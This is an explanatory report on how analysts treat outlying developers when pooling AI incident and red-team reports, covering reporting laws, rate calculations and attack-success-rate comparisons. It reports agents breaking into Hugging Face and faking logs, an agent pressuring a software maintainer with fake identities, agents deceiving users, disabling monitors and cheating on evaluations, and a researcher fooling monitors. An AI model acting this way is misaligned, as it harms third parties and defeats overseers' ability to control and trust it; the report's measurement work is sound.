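# Handling outlying contributors when pooling AI incident and red-team reports from several developers

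## What is pooled and who contributes

Pooling means combining data from several sources to learn something that no single source could show. Medical researchers pool clinical trials, and national measurement laboratories pool their readings of the same physical quantity. Regulators, independent evaluators and industry bodies have begun to do something similar with reports from several artificial intelligence (AI) developers. These reports describe AI systems that misbehaved or that failed under deliberate attack.

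One company's reports often look unlike the rest. It may report five times as many incidents as its competitors, or a kind of failure that nobody else has seen. Whoever combines the data must keep those reports as they are, adjust them, give them less weight or leave them out, and the choice can change the result considerably. No AI-specific standard appears to cover this choice. The available methods come mainly from statistics, medicine, metrology (the science of measurement) and finance. They are somewhat hard to apply to AI reports, because very few companies develop the most advanced AI and because the unusual reports may be the only evidence of a rare failure.

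### Incidents, exposure and rates

An incident is, broadly, an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Legal and technical definitions are narrower, and they do not agree. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared these definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that most policy definitions, including those of the OECD and the European Union's AI Act, are based on harm that has already occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts events that nearly caused harm.

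Even with a definition of an incident, analysts must decide where one incident ends and the next begins. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running commands or visiting websites.) The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and some 700 agents, according to Mission Local. An analyst could record it as one incident, about 700 or more than 17,000. Industry totals also depend on what is counted. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers had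 disclosed between July and October 2026, but put the likely number at over 80 when other documented instances were included.

Red-teamers play the attacker and try to make a system misbehave. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of tested goals, in which the attack worked. This rate depends on the testers' effort and skill, so it cannot simply be added to a count of incidents that nobody tried to cause.

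Here, a contributor is a developer whose reports enter the pool, even if someone else, such as a journalist or a member of the public, wrote them. The developer is the unit that an analyst keeps, adjusts or removes.

Incident counts alone are a poor measure of how prone a developer's systems are to misbehave, because a company that runs ten times as many agents has ten times as many chances of an incident. A rate accounts for this by dividing the count by the exposure, which is the amount of use or testing in which incidents could have occurred, such as the number of agent runs. A run is one task from start to finish. For example, 600 incidents in one million runs is a rate of 600 per million, but the rate would be 60 per million if they had occurred in ten million runs.

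Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports, citing the technology site BleepingComputer, that an unnamed laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about 43 per million. The figure is third-hand, and comparing it with another laboratory's rate per run would require knowing how many runs went into an evaluation.

A pooled estimate is a single figure calculated from the data of all contributors. The simplest version adds up the incidents and divides by the total exposure. If developer *i* has *x*ᵢ incidents in *n*ᵢ runs, and there are *k* developers, then

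pooled rate = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₖ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ).

Under this formula each run counts equally, so a developer with more runs has more influence on the answer.

### The pools of late 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest to a pool of confidential data from several developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot run by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text, and to non-public information on capabilities, internal use and monitoring. METR prepared a private report for each company, agreed with each on what confidential material METR could disclose, and then wrote one public report about the industry. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact information about themselves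 and could withdraw silently before approving any disclosure.

METR used the exercise to judge the industry as a whole. It asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust. Some of the evidence came from a red-team exercise that a member of Anthropic's staff had initiated separately, so even a pool of four contributors may have one type of evidence from only one of them. A similar round was tentatively planned for late 2026.

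California has the most developed legal scheme for AI incident reporting in the United States. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public may also submit reports. Under the statute's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

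From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and send it to the Legislature and the Governor. The law does not require the office to publish the report, although accounts of the law sometimes say it does. Publication still seems likely, because the official listing, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a column for a link to each year's report. The individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

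The statute lists four things that the reporting form must include: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The form does not have to include exposure, such as the number of runs. Unless the office asks for that information or obtains it some other way, it will be able to count incidents but not calculate their rates.

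California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. Sidhu and colleagues point out that New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident outright. The shared definition makes the two states' data easier to combine, but the same event could enter both pools, and adding their totals would count it twice.

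The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline for notifying authorities is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 otherwise. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, notes that the European scheme does not require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents across the industry.

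Federal incident reporting in the United States was still being developed in November 2026. In September unnamed sources told Axios that the White House's new AI framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly (*Scoop*, 2026). On 16 October the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes separate channels, in which developers voluntarily send information on agents that escaped control, and on near misses, to NIST and the NSA, and report cybersecurity incidents to CISA where the law requires it. But Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*,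 names all three agencies as recipients of incident and near-miss information.

A White House task force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Its members heard about progress on national standards for developers' incident reports at a meeting on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

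Developers also share safety information with one another, researchers and governments. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes this continuous exchange from incident reporting, which is a formal notification to a designated authority. Informal exchange can spread word of a new failure quickly, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a failure occurs because nobody has committed to reporting every case.

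Public databases use different sources. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable news media, while the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection, accept submissions from the public. These databases are open to inspection, while the official pools mostly are not. Their coverage depends on what journalists and volunteers happen to notice, and no single classification of failures covers the whole AI Incident Database.

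### How thresholds decide what enters

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm. Two involve death or bodily injury, one from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the other from loss of control of the model. The third involves harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, provided that this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

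At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". KQED attributed this to the absence of death, injury or catastrophic harm and to the exclusion for evaluations. The second reason is open to argument. The exclusion concerns tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill. Mission Local, citing an outside investigation, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But a material increase in catastrophic risk is hard to demonstrate after the fact. The office's view stands for now, so California's first annual report will probably omit the best-known agent incident of the year.

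An empty entry in such a pool may therefore mean that a developer had no serious incidents, had some that fell below the threshold, or did not report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

The federal practices instead define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the limits its operator has set on the task. As Hoefer notes, an incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. The Hugging Face breach appears to fit this definition easily. So does a case that Anthropic disclosed in October, in which a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website.

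According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the word "uninstructed" also excludes actions that an attacker induced, for example by planting hidden commands in text that the agent reads. The agencies treat these actions as instructed, so a successful red-team attack of this kind would not count as a control incident, however alarming the result. An analyst who wants both kinds of evidence has to collect and pool them separately.

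Reporting thresholds may soon change. GovAI recommends that mandatory schemes include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. On 18 November, California announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting, though these are not yet law (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the state adopts them, its incident counts may well rise from one year to the next even if agents behave as before. A developer that applies the wider definition early will look worse than its peers for a while.

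### Three aims and a fictional example

People usually pool reports to estimate a typical rate, compare developers, or discover kinds of failure. How best to treat an extreme contributor depends on which of these is the goal, as a small invented data set illustrates.

The figures below are fictional. Eight developers, A to H, each had one million agent runs. The reports use two scales that METR applies to agent incidents. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection. The last column counts reports that an agent disabled a monitor, meaning a system that watches agents for misbehaviour.

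| Developer | Agent runs | Overreach reports | Deception reports | Disabled-monitor reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 100 | 210 | 0 |
| B | 1,000,000 | 120 | 225 | 0 |
| C | 1,000,000 | 90 | 190 | 0 |
| D | 1,000,000 | 140 | 270 | 0 |
| E | 1,000,000 | 110 | 235 | 0 |
| F | 1,000,000 | 130 | 250 | 0 |
| G | 1,000,000 | 135 | 190 | 0 |
| H | 1,000,000 | 600 | 210 | 3 |
| All | 8,000,000 | 1,425 | 1,780 | 3 |

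With H in the pool, the overreach rate is 178 per million runs (1,425 in eight million). Removing H, one of eight developers, lowers the rate by about a third, to 118 per million (825 in seven million). The deception rate hardly changes, from 222.5 to 224.3 per million, because H's deception rate is unremarkable.

If a regulator wants to know how often agents overreach at a typical developer, 178 is a poor answer, because seven of the eight developers have rates between 90 and 140 and the eighth, H, has a rate of 600. There is a good case for limiting H's influence, or at least for giving 118 alongside 178. But if the regulator wants to know how often agents overreach across all eight million runs, 178 is correct as long as H's reports are accurate, because H's runs belong in the total like any other developer's.

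In a comparison of developers, H's rate is the main finding. It is about five times the average of the others, so removing H as an outlier would defeat the purpose of the comparison. The analyst needs to determine whether H's agents behave differently or H only reports differently. Outsiders can seldom attempt such comparisons with the real pools, because METR tried not to invite them in its public report and California's totals will not name developers.

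Discovering that a behavior can occur does not require estimating its rate. Three reports in eight million runs are far too few to estimate how often agents disable monitors, but if they are genuine, they show that it can happen. All three come from H, so an analyst who dropped H because of its overreach count would lose them without having looked at them. An analyst could reasonably use the same pool to calculate an average that leaves H out, make a comparison that includes it, and describe the three monitor reports in full.

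## Why one developer's reports can be extreme

H reported 600 cases of overreach in a million runs, while the other seven fictional developers averaged 118. H's agents may overreach more often, or H may watch its agents more closely than the others or report cases that the others leave out. The list below gives the main possible causes of an extreme count, and several can act at once.

| Cause | How it makes a developer stand out | Evidence that would point to it |
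|---|---|---|
| Higher failure rate | Its agents misbehave more often | The excess persists when an outside tester runs every developer's agents on the same tasks with the same monitoring |
| More use | More runs give more chances of an incident | The excess disappears after dividing by the number of runs |
| Better detection | It notices more of what its agents do | Its monitors catch more of a set of planted test incidents |
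| Lower reporting threshold | It reports minor events that others keep to themselves | Its excess consists mostly of minor events |
| Different definition | It counts events that others classify as something else | The excess shrinks when one reviewer reclassifies everybody's reports |
| Duplicated or mistaken records | It enters one event several times, or reports events that never happened | A random sample of its reports contains many repeats or false alarms |
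| Deliberate distortion | It inflates its own figures, or its competitors hide theirs | Reports do not match internal logs or the accounts of staff and outsiders |

Dividing by exposure deals only with the second cause. H had as many runs as everyone else, so more use cannot explain its figures.

### How detection and reporting multiply

An incident enters the pool only if it happens, someone notices it and someone then reports it. If all of a developer's reports are genuine and none are duplicates,

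reported rate = true rate × share detected × share reported.

Suppose that the agents of all eight developers overreach 750 times per million runs, and that every developer reports everything it detects. If H detects 80% of these events, it reports 750 × 0.80 = 600 per million runs. If the others detect 16%, they each report 750 × 0.16 = 120, which is very close to their actual average. H then reports five times as many events as each of the others, although all the developers' agents behave the same way.

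Several smaller differences can combine to produce the same result. If the other developers detected 32% of events and reported half of those, they would also report 120 each. A developer that exceeds its peers by a factor of 1.7 on each of the three terms will report about five times as much.

The reported rate alone cannot determine three unknown terms, but it limits them, because a developer cannot catch or report more than 100% of its cases. If H's reports are genuine, its true rate is at least 600 per million. The others could match that rate only if, on average, they missed or withheld about 80% of their own cases, which an investigator can test. If the others were found to catch and report half of their cases, their true rate would be about 236 per million, and H's would be at least two and a half times as high.

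To account for false alarms and duplicates, the right-hand side must also be divided by the share of reports that are genuine and distinct. If that share is one half, the reported rate is twice what it should be. Differences in definition are harder to correct for, because the developers' "true rates" then refer to different things. Someone has to reclassify the reports under one definition before the rates can be compared.

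### Hospitals and cars

English hospitals offer a partial test of whether a high reporting rate is a sign of danger, because they have long reported patient safety incidents to a national system and researchers can compare their reporting rates with independent information about each hospital. *Trends in Healthcare Incident Reporting and Relationship to Safety and Quality Data in Acute Hospitals* (Hutchinson et al., 2009) found that hospitals with higher reporting rates tended to have a better safety culture on independent measures, such as staff surveys. It found no apparent link between reporting rates and standardised mortality ratios, which compare a hospital's deaths with the number expected for its patients. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell et al., 2015) also found no association between reporting rates and mortality.

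These are correlations, and mortality is a crude measure of safety because most incidents do not kill anyone. The studies therefore do not prove that hospitals with many reports are safer, but they do give a strong reason not to rank hospitals by their number of reports. Pooled AI reports are harder to check because there is no established equivalent of the mortality ratio to compare them against.

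Car crash reports show how much detection can matter. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, requires manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was in use. Tesla accounted for 273 (about 70%) of the 392 crashes in the regulator's first summary, published in June 2022, and Honda for 90. Tesla's cars send it data automatically, so it can learn of crashes that a manufacturer relying on customer complaints would never hear about. Tesla also had a large number of cars with such a system on the road. The regulator warned that manufacturers' access to crash data varied widely and that it had not adjusted the counts for the number of vehicles or the distance driven. The figures are several years old and the regulator has since changed its reporting rules, but these differences still make manufacturers' counts hard to compare.

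### Amazon's million reports

A recent case involving AI combined several of these causes. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, to which online companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material. NCMEC's statistics page *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023 and 67,000 for 2024. NCMEC's *Spike in Online Crimes Against Children a Wake-Up Call* (2025) gives 6,835 for the first half of 2024 and 440,419 for the first half of 2025. A senior vice president at NCMEC called the increases alarming.

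The New York Times gave a slightly higher figure for the first half of 2025, 485,000 reports, of which Amazon had sent 380,000. The newspaper wrongly presented them as a flood of AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn explained the error in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* in January 2026, after Bloomberg had investigated. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. They came from scanning data that Amazon meant to use for training its models, with software that compared the files with a database of known images of real victims.

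The confusion came partly from the reporting form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for new AI-generated images, for users' attempts to make them, and for old images in training data. According to Pfefferkorn, NCMEC had known for at least a year that companies used the box in different ways. A company could explain its use in a free-text field, but Amazon's reports contained very little detail.

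Amazon had also chosen a low threshold for a match. Its spokesperson said that the company preferred to report too much rather than miss something, and that this produced many false positives (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, The Star, 2026, a reprint of the Bloomberg article). Fallon McNulty, who heads the CyberTipline, called Amazon's volume "really an outlier."

In an April letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) wrote that it had reported 1,098,047 possible matches from training data in 2025. After human review, the company confirmed 4,376 of them and retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6%. False alarms had therefore inflated the count about 250-fold. These are Amazon's own figures, and the Senate Judiciary Committee has repeated them but does not appear to have checked them independently.

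A developer may also report more because it scans more. Amazon searched billions of pieces of public content, according to its transparency report for 2025. Without similar figures from other companies, nobody can calculate whose training data contained the most abuse material per file.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, more than 1.1 million of them from Amazon AI Services, the account that Amazon used for these scans. The web page gave the same total in May 2026, but by August it gave "more than 400,000". NCMEC does not explain the change on the page, though removing Amazon's retracted reports would account for nearly all of it. A researcher who used the earlier total would have overstated the number of AI-related reports almost fourfold.

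Amazon may not be the largest source of confirmed material from training data. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) lists more than 12,000 reports of such material outside the Amazon AI Services account, nearly three times the number Amazon confirmed. This comparison is unreliable because the other reports may not have had the same review. The 12,000 reports are also hard to reconcile with the Bloomberg article, in which NCMEC said other companies had made only "a handful of reports" from training data.

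NCMEC warned about the quality of the reports as well as their number. Those from Amazon AI Services contained no information investigators could act on. Among reporters that sent at least 100 reports in 2025, Amazon AI Services was also one of 12 for which more than half the reports lacked enough information to show where the offence had occurred. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned of the false positives only in January 2026. It could hardly have found them itself, because Amazon had sent neither the files nor their digital fingerprints.

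A company can also stand out because it labels AI material carefully. Between 2023 and 2025, companies marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated in their reports, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. A company that marked all of its AI-generated files would have looked far worse than one that marked none.

Legal changes can have just as large an effect. After a 2024 law required platforms to report child sex trafficking, such reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to the law and regards the new figure as more realistic.

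Amazon's figures will probably fall in 2026, regardless of what its training data contain. The company now has people review matches before it reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. NCMEC has already noted significant improvements in Amazon's reports.

### METR's 44 agent incidents

One company also dominates the public part of METR's collection of agent incidents, though for different reasons. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. They came from three places:

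| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 |
| Public documents: Anthropic | 21 |
| Public documents: OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies in METR's assessment, anonymously | 2 |
| All | 44 |

Anthropic supplied 21 of the 24 public incidents, all from system cards, the documents that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and behaviour. OpenAI supplied the other three, all from a single blog post. Google and Meta, which also took part in METR's assessment, supplied none.

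An incident entered the public part of the collection only if the developer noticed it and published a sufficiently detailed description, and the AI agent METR used to search public documents found that description. A company that writes long and candid system cards will therefore have more incidents in the collection than one that publishes little. For example, if Anthropic had published 70% of its known incidents and OpenAI 10%, their counts of 21 and 3 would both correspond to 30 known incidents. These percentages are invented, but nothing in the collection rules them out.

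A single document can also change the result. Thirteen of Anthropic's incidents came from the system card for Mythos Preview, seven from the one for Opus 4.7 and one from the one for Opus 4.6. Without the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's total would be eight. The collection does not record how many runs lay behind each incident.

The 18 incidents from METR's own evaluations do not solve the problem, because their number does not show how often such incidents occur. METR found more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated and included only those that seemed most interesting in a quick, informal review, which is a sensible way to choose examples for a report on what agents can do. The two anonymous incidents cannot be counted for or against any particular company.

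METR left out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it notes that many public descriptions contain too little information to grade with confidence. It also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not disclose.

One developer's reports may be extreme because it detects incidents better or worse than the others do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the companies' monitoring systems as varying in quality. A company with weak monitoring could have few incidents to publish even if it published every one it knew of.

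The collection is much better evidence of what agents can do than of which developer's agents are worst. It includes 25 incidents with both overreach and deception, and five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

A comparison is more informative when one tester runs all the models and looks for misbehaviour in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this in July 2026, although it did not set out to study misbehaviour. It gave agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks, let them use the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

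According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some agents went far beyond the challenge and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

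Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. AISI tested seven models, and it did not run them equally often:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

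AISI found such actions in ten runs, only one of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving nine for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had only slightly more runs than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the number of runs explains little of the gap. Differences in detection and reporting probably explain little of it either, because AISI reviewed the full set of runs itself. Detection could still matter if one model hid its actions better than another.

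Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two models only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 cases came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine separate decisions to misbehave would be.

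The test conditions further complicate the comparison. In some runs AISI had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed it had to go beyond its task to solve the challenge. A fair comparison would need to account for how many of these runs each model had. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the misconfiguration is only part of the explanation. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

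Experts disagree about how much the models are to blame. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasised the human decisions behind the test, since the testers had asked the agents to hack and the agents did so. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, argued that similar behaviour at several developers points to a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. If he is right, a developer with many reports may have the same problem as its peers to a greater degree, or people may just have noticed it more.

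The results are some evidence that Mythos 5 was more prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to this kind of misbehaviour under these conditions. They do not show that Anthropic's models in general are worse, or that Mythos 5 would behave this way in ordinary use.

### Finding out why H is extreme

H reported 210 cases of deception, slightly fewer than the other developers' average of 224. Better monitoring in general would probably raise this count as well as H's extreme one. If H detected 80% of deception and the others only 16%, H's agents would have to deceive about a fifth as often as the others' to produce these figures, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

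Explanations specific to overreach fit more easily. H may use a tool that records every attempt to leave the permitted area, define overreach more broadly, or have agents that really overreach more.

Reading a sample of the reports is a good first step because it takes little effort. A reviewer could read 100 of H's 600 overreach reports alongside reports from the other developers, without knowing which developer wrote which. If 80 of H's 100 were duplicates, false alarms or events that the others would not count, the estimate for H would fall from 600 to about 120, which would eliminate the excess. Amazon's case suggests that such a check can be decisive, but only if the reports contain enough detail for a reviewer to judge them.

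Reports can't show what the other developers missed, so an investigator could plant harmless test incidents in each developer's systems and count how many the monitors catch. In a related test, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, played the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which stood in for a model's reasoning. Comparing developers would require a similar test at each one, and planted incidents may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

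The timing of an increase can also help identify its cause. Pfefferkorn calculates that Amazon AI Services went from an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. A sudden jump suggests a change in detection or reporting if it follows a new scanner or reporting rule, and a change in behaviour if it follows a new model. However, developers often make both kinds of change at about the same time, and then the timing doesn't show which one caused the increase.

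Deliberate distortion is probably the hardest cause to establish, because proving it requires internal logs or testimony from staff. Developers generally have more reason to hide incidents than to invent them, since a high count looks bad to customers and regulators. An investigator who suspects distortion should therefore examine the seven developers with low counts as well as H.

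## Comparing developers on one measure

H's 600 overreach reports are easy to compare with the others' average of 118 because, in this fictional example, every developer had a million runs, used the same scale and counted in the same way. Real developers have little reason to standardize their reports unless somebody asks them to, so an analyst has to put the reports on a common scale before calling any of them extreme.

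### A common scale

A rate needs a denominator, and there is usually more than one candidate. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Santoro makes an exception for self-driving cars, because regulators can count crashes per million miles. In healthcare, the same harms would give different rates if divided by model outputs, by decisions clinicians make with the model's help, or by patient visits in which the model is active.

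Agents pose the same problem. Suppose that H's agents take 50 actions in an average run and the other developers' agents take ten. H then has about five times the others' rate per run, but nearly the same rate per action (12.0 reports per million actions, compared with 11.8). Both comparisons are legitimate. A customer who hands over a whole task probably cares about the rate per run, while an engineer who wants to know how readily an agent oversteps at each step would prefer the rate per action. The analyst should choose before looking at the results, because choosing afterwards can make almost any developer look ordinary.

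When developers' definitions differ, an analyst can compare them only on the events that all of them report. If three of eight developers include near misses, the analyst can exclude near misses and compare all eight, or include near misses and compare only those three.

Severity grades are harder to align. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research graded each of the same ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, conventionally called "fair", on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Ten incidents is a very small sample, but grades that eight companies' own staff assign to different incidents are unlikely to be more consistent. It is safer to have the same reviewers grade every company's reports without seeing the developer's name. A language model may be able to help.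 Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the reviewers' consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, though the researchers had refined its instructions on those same ten incidents.

The analyst must also remove duplicates and decide what to count. The same event can reach a pool through the developer, a journalist and a member of the public, so records that share a date, a model and an affected system should be checked for duplicates. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of one failure are one incident or many. The UK institute's 19 unsanctioned actions, for instance, could also count as ten runs or as fewer episodes. Recording actions, runs and separate episodes for every developer lets the analyst compare developers by the same unit.

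### Repeated attempts

Red-team results depend heavily on how many times the testers try. If an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then

probability of at least one success in *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

An attack that works 2% of the time succeeds at least once in 100 tries with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. For equally vulnerable systems, one developer could therefore report a 2% success rate per try and another could report 87% per 100 tries.

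Using the formula to convert one figure into the other is usually unreliable, because attempts are seldom independent in the way the formula requires. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

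This is probably because some targets are much harder than others. If attempts succeed 4% of the time on half of the targets and never on the other half, the average success rate for one attempt is 2%. After 100 attempts per target, the success rate is 49%, compared with 87% if every target had a 2% chance. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore lets the chance of success vary according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The simple formula, using the average chance, still holds if every attempt uses a freshly drawn request, but not if red-teamers repeatedly try the same request, as many do.

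*The Great Pretender* (2026) measures an attack's reliability by counting it as successful only if every attempt works. With ten independent attempts, an attack that works 90% of the time would score 35% under this rule and almost 100% under the usual one, which requires only one success.

### When attack success rates are comparable

According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

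Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear breach of the first condition in an earlier study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. The study reported a success rate of 89% for one method and 31% for a rival. But the first figure came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the second came from generating only one. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the two figures do not show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each. At least one of the 50 attempts succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in another study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

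The judge is the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, and its mistakes can breach the second condition:

measured rate = true rate × share of successes recognised + (1 − true rate) × share of failures mistaken for successes.

In an example from the same paper, attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. But the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly missed successes on the other. The paper cites a real case in which automatic judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. Such errors could make a developer an outlier through no fault of its own. If people check a sample of each developer's results by hand, the analyst can estimate the two shares and solve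 the equation for the true rate.

Results can differ far more than this from one judge to another. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. A program that looked for phrases of refusal counted 96.0% of the attacks as successful, while a language model that assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 responses from one of the three models tested and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The 96.0% is clearly too high as a measure of harmful answers, though nobody had checked the second judge's accuracy either.

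Current system cards report success rates in several ways. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives results for 10, 15 and 200 attempts in different tests. In a coding test with 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but 13 scenarios (32.5%) had at least one success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise includes one test that averages over individual queries and another in which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

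The two cards come closest to each other on a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. These are the chances of at least one success within 15 attempts:

| Model | 1,130 attacks (Anthropic's card) | 1,810 attacks (OpenAI's card) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 8.5% |

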